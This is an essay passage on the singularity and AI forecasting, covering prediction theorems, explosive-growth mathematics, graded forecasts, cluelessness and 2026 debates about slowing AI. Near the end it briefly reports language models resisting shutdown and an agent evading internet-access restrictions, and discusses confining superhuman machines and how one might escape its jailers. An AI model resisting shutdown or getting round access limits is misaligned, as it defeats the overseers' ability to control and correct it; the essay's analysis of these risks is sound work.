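The predictor "infers" Γ if it can reliably answer every question of the form "does Γ have the value γ?" For each γ there must be some set-up *x* such that, in every history where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. This standard is lenient, since a predictor can meet it by accident.

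Wolpert's first theorem is that no predictor can infer everything. To prove it, Wolpert has the predictor say whether its own answer is "no". To be right, it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". Giving the predictor a team of assistants doesn't help, because the theorem then applies to the whole team.

Under his second theorem, two predictors, Alice and Bob, can't both infer each other if the set-up of one never restricts the set-up of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. They can't both be right. If Bob correctly answers yes, then Alice answers yes, wrongly predicting that Bob answers no. If Bob correctly answers no, then Alice answers no, wrongly predicting that Bob answers yes.

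These proofs would hold even in a deterministic universe with a finite number of states, and for machines more powerful than any Turing machine. They don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. They therefore limit a superintelligence as much as they limit us, and two rival superintelligences couldn't both be infallible about each other. But one mind may still be able to infer another that can't infer it, so a superior mind might predict us very well.

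The theorems are also about guaranteed answers, while most people who wonder what a superior civilisation will do would accept probabilities. A machine that was wrong only about its own answers would still forecast better than anyone ever has, and Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong in a "limited sense".

### Growth that reaches infinity

A different reason for expecting a wall across the future comes from equations in which something grows to infinity by a definite date. Suppose that *x* is a quantity that speeds up its own growth, such as the level of technology, and that

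dx/dt = k x^(1+a).

Here *k* is the yearly growth rate at the start, and *a* determines how the growth rate changes as *x* gets larger. If *x* is 1 at the start and *a* isn't zero, the solution is

x = (1 − akt)^(−1/a).

When *a* is positive, the expression in brackets reaches zero at time t = 1/(ak), and *x* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. When *a* is zero, growth is exponential and *x* is finite at every date. The table shows the results for growth that starts at 2 per cent a year (k = 0.02).

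| a | Years until *x* first doubles | Years until *x* is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 29.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 34.5 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 34.7 | Never |

Forecasting a date with this equation requires an estimate of *a*, and the middle column shows how little early data can help. A historian who measured the first doubling to within a year couldn't tell growth that explodes in 5,000 years from growth that never does. If the best estimate of *a* is 0.1 but the true value might be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the date could be 333 to 1,000 years away.

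No amount of technology is infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before it reaches infinity. This does not establish when it will stop or what will replace it.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type to the history of the world's population, with *a* very close to 1. It gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Its forecast for 2000 was about 6.9 billion people, reasonably close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. For early October 2026 it gives about 1.7 trillion, but the true figure is a little over 8 billion. Growth had begun to slow around 1970 as people chose to have fewer children. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this case to show the danger of extrapolating accelerating growth. Popper had made the general point that a trend, unlike a law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind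 it change.

### Two years, one year, six months

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the best known version of this mathematics for thinking machines in *The Singularity*. He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for the halving series that Hutter also uses, in which speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. This is growth with *a* equal to 1, as in the first row of the table. Chalmers adds the assumption that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last.

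After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, with a day and a half left. After twenty, two minutes would be left, and the next generation would have to design, manufacture and install its successor in one minute. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the series before it became infinite, but argues that speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human level in a short time, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits.

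The series can fail long before it reaches those limits. If every generation needs one extra month in a factory, however fast its designers think, twenty generations take four years and twenty months. In the long run, speed then doubles once a month instead of becoming infinite in a finite time. This removes the mathematical singularity, but the change would still be extraordinarily fast.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement. This answers the formal point, but he must then defend the claim his critics doubt, that every machine can produce a successor better by at least that amount.

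### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis mainly because research tends to yield less as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. His best example is computer chips, because machines run on them. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because of a huge increase in people and money. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold over that period.

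He also points out how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. With exponential growth of 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

Falling productivity slows an explosion, but whether it prevents one depends on how quickly research effort grows. Suppose that, as the machines doing the research improve, effort rises in proportion to x^p and the yield per unit of effort falls in proportion to x^(−q). The yearly growth rate is then k x^(p−q), so *a* in the earlier equation equals p − q.

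Thorstad's figures for chips allow a rough estimate of *q*. Doubling every two years for 43 years is about a three-million-fold improvement, and if productivity fell eighteen-fold over that improvement, *q* is about 0.19. If machines twice as good did twice as much research, *p* would be 1 and *a* would be about 0.8, far above the level needed for explosive growth. If they did only 10 per cent more, because experiments and factories held up the work, *p* would be about 0.14, *a* would be negative and growth would slow down. Thorstad's best example is therefore compatible with either outcome. His argument is stronger when he asks why any such relation should hold while intelligence grows a thousandfold, since the equation for population stopped holding after a long time.

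In the 1998 debate, Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become enormously faster without much change in the rate of progress. Finney replied, in the messages he and colleagues collected, that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter. His answer was reasonable in 1998, but he gave no date by which the effect should appear.

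Hanson thought the real dispute was about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become superhuman and hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected the whole change within decades, most of it in a few years. Hanson also called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce great intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that at three points a decade, scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years.

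### Grading old forecasts

Some forecasts of when superhuman machines would arrive are now old enough to grade. Chalmers lists several of them and adds his own.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Wrong, on the usual reading |
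| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level artificial intelligence by 2030 | Still open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Probably not before 2040, but more likely than not before 2100 | Still open |

Good gave only a probability, so a single miss doesn't prove that he was unreasonable, though it counts against him. Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023. That forecast was not very precise, because someone could still defend it by saying that fast enough computers existed by then and were the "means" he predicted. His window of 2005 to 2030 is a better forecast to grade. He was right that nothing superhuman would appear before 2005, and he has until 2030 for the rest.

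Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware. In 2010 Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide, because the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Much of the progress since then has come from training fairly general methods on far more computing power and data, so Vinge's reliance on hardware looks better than it did in 2010.

Famous forecasts make a poor sample, because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between the dates that experts and non-experts gave, and the predictions that had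 already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

### Reviews of long-range forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true by then, but for computers and communications the figure was about 80 per cent. In those fields one trend, the falling cost of computing, continued steadily throughout the period.

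In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasts made by different methods. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were comparatively good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

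In political forecasting, how much expertise helps depends on the subject. Philip Tetlock and colleagues re-examined probabilities that specialists and educated generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) concludes, more discouragingly, that we can't learn much from past forecasts about whether long-range forecasting works. Often nobody knows how much effort went into old forecasts, and most give no probabilities and are too vague to grade. A forecast that something "may" happen by 2050, for example, can't be proved wrong.

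None of these studies includes a change as large as the one Vinge described. The studies support some trust in measured trends over a decade or two, and in specialists' opinions about whether something can be done. Applying the studies' error rates to superintelligence means assuming it resembles the technologies on Kahn and Wiener's list.

### How forecasts are doing now

Recent forecasts about AI often come with probabilities and clear conditions, which makes them easier to check, and many have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave an average of 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

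Progress since then has been even faster on one harder test, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025. QbitAI reports, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), that the best score at launch was about 5 per cent and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent fourteen months later. The two scores are not for identical sets of problems, because Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

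The corrections explain very little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would have been under 9 per cent on the sound ones. But a test that a machine has almost completed can no longer measure progress, and mathematics problems with definite answers are a small part of people's work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel uses a far more demanding standard. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

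People who quote the year 2050 often leave out that assumption. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance that the system exists by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would give better than even odds only for a later date. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

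The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Around the end of 2025 the group revised its model, and its estimates moved into the 2030s, still more than a decade before the panel's median. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The average doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

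Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings. That is a little over two years at four months per doubling, and about four years at seven months. Either way, the trend would reach 2,000 hours well before 2050, so people who expect AGI around then must think that the trend will slow down or that, even if it continues, long computer tasks are a poor measure of whether a machine could do every professional's job.

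The two groups are therefore forecasting slightly different events, so their dates would still differ somewhat even if they agreed about everything else. Later events will help show why their dates differ. If the doublings continue into 2028 but companies still need most of their professionals, the panel will have been right about what the tasks fail to measure. If the doublings slow down, the extrapolation will have failed in the way Popper warned of.

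### Arrival and aftermath

Nearly all these forecasts are about when a machine will reach some level of ability. There is almost no track record for forecasts of what happens afterwards, which is the subject of the unpredictability thesis. Most forecasts of the aftermath have the conditional form that Popper allowed. For example, Bostrom says that *if* superintelligence exists, it will probably spread through space, and nobody can check that until superintelligence exists.

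Some predictions have been partly tested on weaker systems. Omohundro expected in 2008 that machines would resist being switched off whatever their goals, and in 2025 Palisade Research found that some language models sometimes did, though clearer instructions often stopped them. Max More expected institutions to slow the effects of AI, and economists can now compare the spread of chatbots with that of electric power. These tests involve machines that people still largely direct, so they are relevant to the early stages of a transition. We have not measured how quickly they become less relevant as the transition proceeds.

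Accurate forecasts of when such machines will arrive also wouldn't show that anyone can forecast what follows. Vinge based his dates on a trend in hardware and a guess at how much hardware a mind requires. To forecast the aftermath, he would have needed to know the goals of the new minds, how many of them there would be and who could stop them. If a machine more intelligent than any human appears in 2029, Vinge will have been right about his window, but his claim that nobody could know what comes next will still need a separate test. People would have to write down specific forecasts of the aftermath beforehand, with odds, and somebody would have to be able to compare them with what happened.

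## How a society can decide when it cannot foresee the outcome

Governments and companies have to decide whether to build superhuman machines, and how fast, long before anyone can check forecasts of the aftermath. As Bostrom pointed out in 1998, anyone who believed the unpredictability thesis would have no reason to try to influence the outcome. The thesis is as much a problem for enthusiasts as for people who are afraid, because someone who knew nothing about the aftermath would have no grounds for hope or dread.

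Philosophers call this predicament "cluelessness", and they have mostly argued about it using much smaller decisions.

### Helping an old lady across the road

In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known what would follow, and Lenman argued that we are nearly always in his position. Most of the consequences of our actions lie far in the future and we can't foresee them, so he doubted that we could decide how to act by considering consequences.

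The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how easily a small act can have large, unforeseeable effects. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you both run slightly late for the rest of your journeys and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born, and everything that person does is partly a result of your stopping. Greaves points out that the number of people affected probably grows with each generation, whereas earlier philosophers had hoped that such effects would die away.

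The actual effects do not cancel out either. Suppose that helping the old lady does 1 unit of good and has ten thousand later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. The later effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other, far more than the good done by helping her. The chance that helping her makes the world better overall is about 50.4 per cent.

The later effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. The later effects therefore average zero, and the expected value of helping is still 1. You have a reason to help even though you have almost no idea whether helping will turn out for the best.

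Lenman objected that this reasoning treats two possibilities as equally likely because we have no evidence favouring either, and that this principle can contradict itself. For example, splitting extinction into several kinds lowers the probability it gives to survival. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often start from an assumption of this kind, and someone who rejected all such assumptions would have no reason to trust what the trials seem to show.

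### When the reasons don't match

Greaves thinks another kind of case is much harder. A charity that gives out bed nets against malaria prevents the deaths of children, and researchers can estimate how many. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images of each other. There is no agreed way to weigh them, and we can't treat the odds as fifty-fifty just because the debate is unsettled.

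*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the easy and the hard cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The line might be difficult to draw because even helping the old lady makes it slightly more likely that she will live another ten years, which has predictable effects on her family and her pension fund.

Wherever the line lies, building a superhuman machine is surely one of the hard cases. Such a machine might cure most diseases or kill everybody, and we have specific arguments for taking each possibility seriously. Building it and not building it are therefore not symmetrical, so we can't leave the unknown effects out of the calculation. But these arguments also mean that we aren't totally ignorant, so Bostrom's conclusion that steering would be pointless doesn't follow.

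Greaves adds that decisions to go to war, raise taxes or have children all have the same structure, and that most people make them without being paralysed.

### One percentage point

A forecaster can help choose between two policies without foreseeing the outcome. Suppose a government can let developers build a superhuman machine now or make them wait five years. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose medicine developed by the machine would save a tenth of them. Waiting would then mean 30 million more deaths. Suppose also that the machine has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion of us if developers build it now, and 9 per cent if they wait.

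| Policy | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Lives lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 800 million | 0 | 800 million |
| Wait five years | 720 million | 30 million | 750 million |

A shift of one percentage point is enough to favour waiting. The figures are invented, apart from the population and the number of deaths, but they show that the government needs to know whether waiting lowers the risk by more than three eighths of a percentage point (30 million deaths divided by a population of 8 billion). It can judge this without a description of the posthuman world.

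Now suppose that waiting might backfire, because a more careless country could build the machine first. If waiting is as likely to raise the risk by one percentage point as to lower it by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out, and the government should build now to save the 30 million. It should wait only if it is at least 69 per cent confident that waiting lowers the risk.

But perhaps the evidence doesn't support any particular level of confidence. In that case, Greaves suggests describing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every estimate in the set. If the estimates run from a one-point fall in risk to a one-point rise, both policies are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better on any estimate, so neither policy is permissible.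 She prefers a third rule, on which it is indeterminate whether waiting is permissible, because this seems to explain why such choices feel uncomfortable. She also allows that the ordinary approach, with a single set of odds, may be right.

These rules don't determine what the government should do, but it can use them to identify which research is worth paying for. If research narrowed the range to a fall of between half a point and one point, waiting would be the better choice under every estimate, even though we would know no more than before about the world after the machine.

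### The trouble with "unknowable"

People won't do that research if they think there is nothing to find out. This was part of Sandberg's objection to the claim that "we cannot predict anything", which he said works like an appeal to the will of God. Hanson made the same complaint directly to Vinge. He wrote that the word "unknowable" stopped a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that many of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to scold those admirers.

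Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the change came gradually it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". He told the email list that his restatement of the idea left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. By then Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally, though he couldn't see why Vinge still liked the word.

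The word "singularity" can be defended as a warning that our models will fail. People who work out a detailed picture of the future tend to believe it more than the evidence warrants, and may then do something irreversible because of it. The warning is useful to a planner who is about to commit everything to one model.

Admitting that we can't foresee the outcome isn't a very reliable safeguard against overconfidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he couldn't model the singularity, yet he was confident that it would be good, since superintelligent minds would be better than we are at working out what is good and doing it. He now argues that building such minds with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Stating odds and reasons seems to protect better, because other people can challenge them.

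### Keeping options open

A society that can't tell which course is best can at least avoid those it couldn't reverse. Suppose it must choose between two permanent ways of governing superhuman machines, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. A guess is worth 50 on average. If a trial would identify the better one 80 per cent of the time, choosing after the trial is worth 80 on average, so the trial is worth running if it reduces that value by less than 30.

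In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz call predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They recommend learning from experience, watching the present closely and building institutions that can adapt. Bostrom answers that each of these depends on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and somebody has to foresee which institutions will be able to adapt. Even a fire brigade, which doesn't know which house will burn next, has to predict that houses will burn and that water will put most fires out. Bostrom also favours flexible plans, but thinks there may be traps that we can avoid only by foreseeing them.

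Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, recommend a similar approach, which they call resilience. They want measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as better defences against hackers, and they distrust drastic restrictions based on speculation. Their approach works well when a society can survive its first mistakes, but it offers little protection against a mistake that nobody survives.

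One could try to keep such a mistake reversible by confining the machine. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman devices, examine their results and use them safely. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute of the jailers' time would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan an escape. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than unrestricted machines, so competitors would choose the dangerous kind.

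### Buying time

A slower transition, like the soft takeoff Vinge hoped for, would let people see the results of one step before taking the next.

Extra time helps only if people know what to look for, and Vinge suggested imagining several futures and asking what early symptoms each would have. In one of them, software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold gain in hardware adds no more than the last one did, and the singularity never arrives. The symptom would be that programmers kept designing large systems piece by piece and the systems kept failing. If the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machines, giving good results without being fully predictable, the singularity was probably coming. He expected to see this within ten or fifteen years. Language models, which people train instead of writing line by line, fit the second description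 fairly well, though they appeared later than he expected. He also listed as symptoms persistent unemployment caused by technology, and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

Slowing down makes people wait longer for the benefits, as in the example of the 30 million lives. It may also be impossible. Vinge argued that even if every government were terrified of the singularity, progress would continue, because advances in automation are so advantageous that a ban only ensures somebody else gets them first. He most feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race. He pictured two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win permanently, spying on each other and taking ever larger risks in the final hours.

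He argues that competition makes it hard to slow down but also makes speed more dangerous. That danger gives both rivals a reason to want an agreement. Whether they can reach one depends largely on whether each can check that the other is keeping to it.

### Setting the starting conditions

Even if nobody can stop the singularity, people might still influence what kind of minds come first and in what circumstances. In 1993 Vinge compared this to choosing where an avalanche starts, and he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. If Bostrom's track hypothesis is correct, the values present at the start could determine nearly everything that follows, so those values would be the most important thing to get right.

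That is also the best reason to be cautious about it. If a medieval council could have fixed the values of all later generations, it would have made serfdom and the burning of heretics permanent, believing this was right. We presumably have errors of our own that we can't see. People who share this worry would rather shape institutions than values. In the 1998 debate, the novelist David Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people being able to hold one another to account, which requires open information. Institutions like these can correct mistakes that their founders didn't notice. But they work at human speed, and they may protect nobody if one group controls machines that the others can't resist.

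### Making people more intelligent

Vinge preferred what he called intelligence amplification, using computers and networks to extend human minds instead of replacing them. He thought this would be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in producing human minds. It would also let people take part in the change. He wrote that the best we could ask for was that humans become their own successors, so that a memory of their origins would soften any injustice that occurred.

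Several of his proposals have since become real. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also used computers. Today, though, a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs. He also thought that a link carrying 100 bits a second from the brain would greatly help people who had had strokes. In 2023 researchers in California reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke could produce 78 words a minute through electrodes on her brain, about half the speed of conversation. This is a great benefit to her, but it restores an ordinary ability rather than creating a superhuman one.

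Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a new mind, but he conceded that he couldn't. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. Like Pearce's biohackers, enhanced humans would also struggle to keep pace with machines, because programs are easier to improve than people.

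### Decisions that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which decisions people could leave until they have superhuman advisers. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the past century's discoveries arriving ten times faster while people still make decisions at the usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would then have been over in about 31 hours.

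One might think it best to concentrate on getting trustworthy machines and let the machines deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for many problems, but they list others where the chance to act may close before good advice is available:

- A small group could use AI to seize power, and nobody could undo this later by asking a machine for advice.
- The first countries or firms to reach the resources of the solar system might keep them permanently.
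- Early laws and habits may settle how people treat digital minds, if some of these have interests that matter.
- People will have to decide how far to trust AI systems before they have experience of systems more intelligent than themselves.

This list is a forecast, since someone has to predict which options will be lost. But it requires much less prediction than describing the world that follows, and an error in it does fairly little harm if the measures are modest. The larger danger is that a hurried rule becomes permanent.

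Not knowing the outcome can make an early agreement easier. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to claim the Moon. Nobody had landed there yet, and neither superpower could be sure that it would be first. A country that had already landed first would have had much less reason to sign.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In July 2026 the signatories of an open letter called for a more measured pace of AI development, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did the same in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They did so partly because they wanted time to understand what the new systems do. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress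 across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would accept them too.

Evaluators can help narrow the range of estimates, as in the government example. The other two steps answer Vinge's argument about competition. Competition had already affected Anthropic's policy. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) describes how, in February, the company dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

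Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. Companies can evidently pause when they see a specific failure, which supports the case for reacting to events if failures appear early and do limited damage.

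The US administration rejected slowing down AI development. *Winning the Race*, its action plan of July 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. On this view, a pause in America would leave the decision to China. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had earlier written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This relies on one person to react correctly, and he might have very little time to do so if events moved as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

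The administration did accept some measures that don't require anyone to slow down. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A few days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next exchange between the United States and China is due by November.
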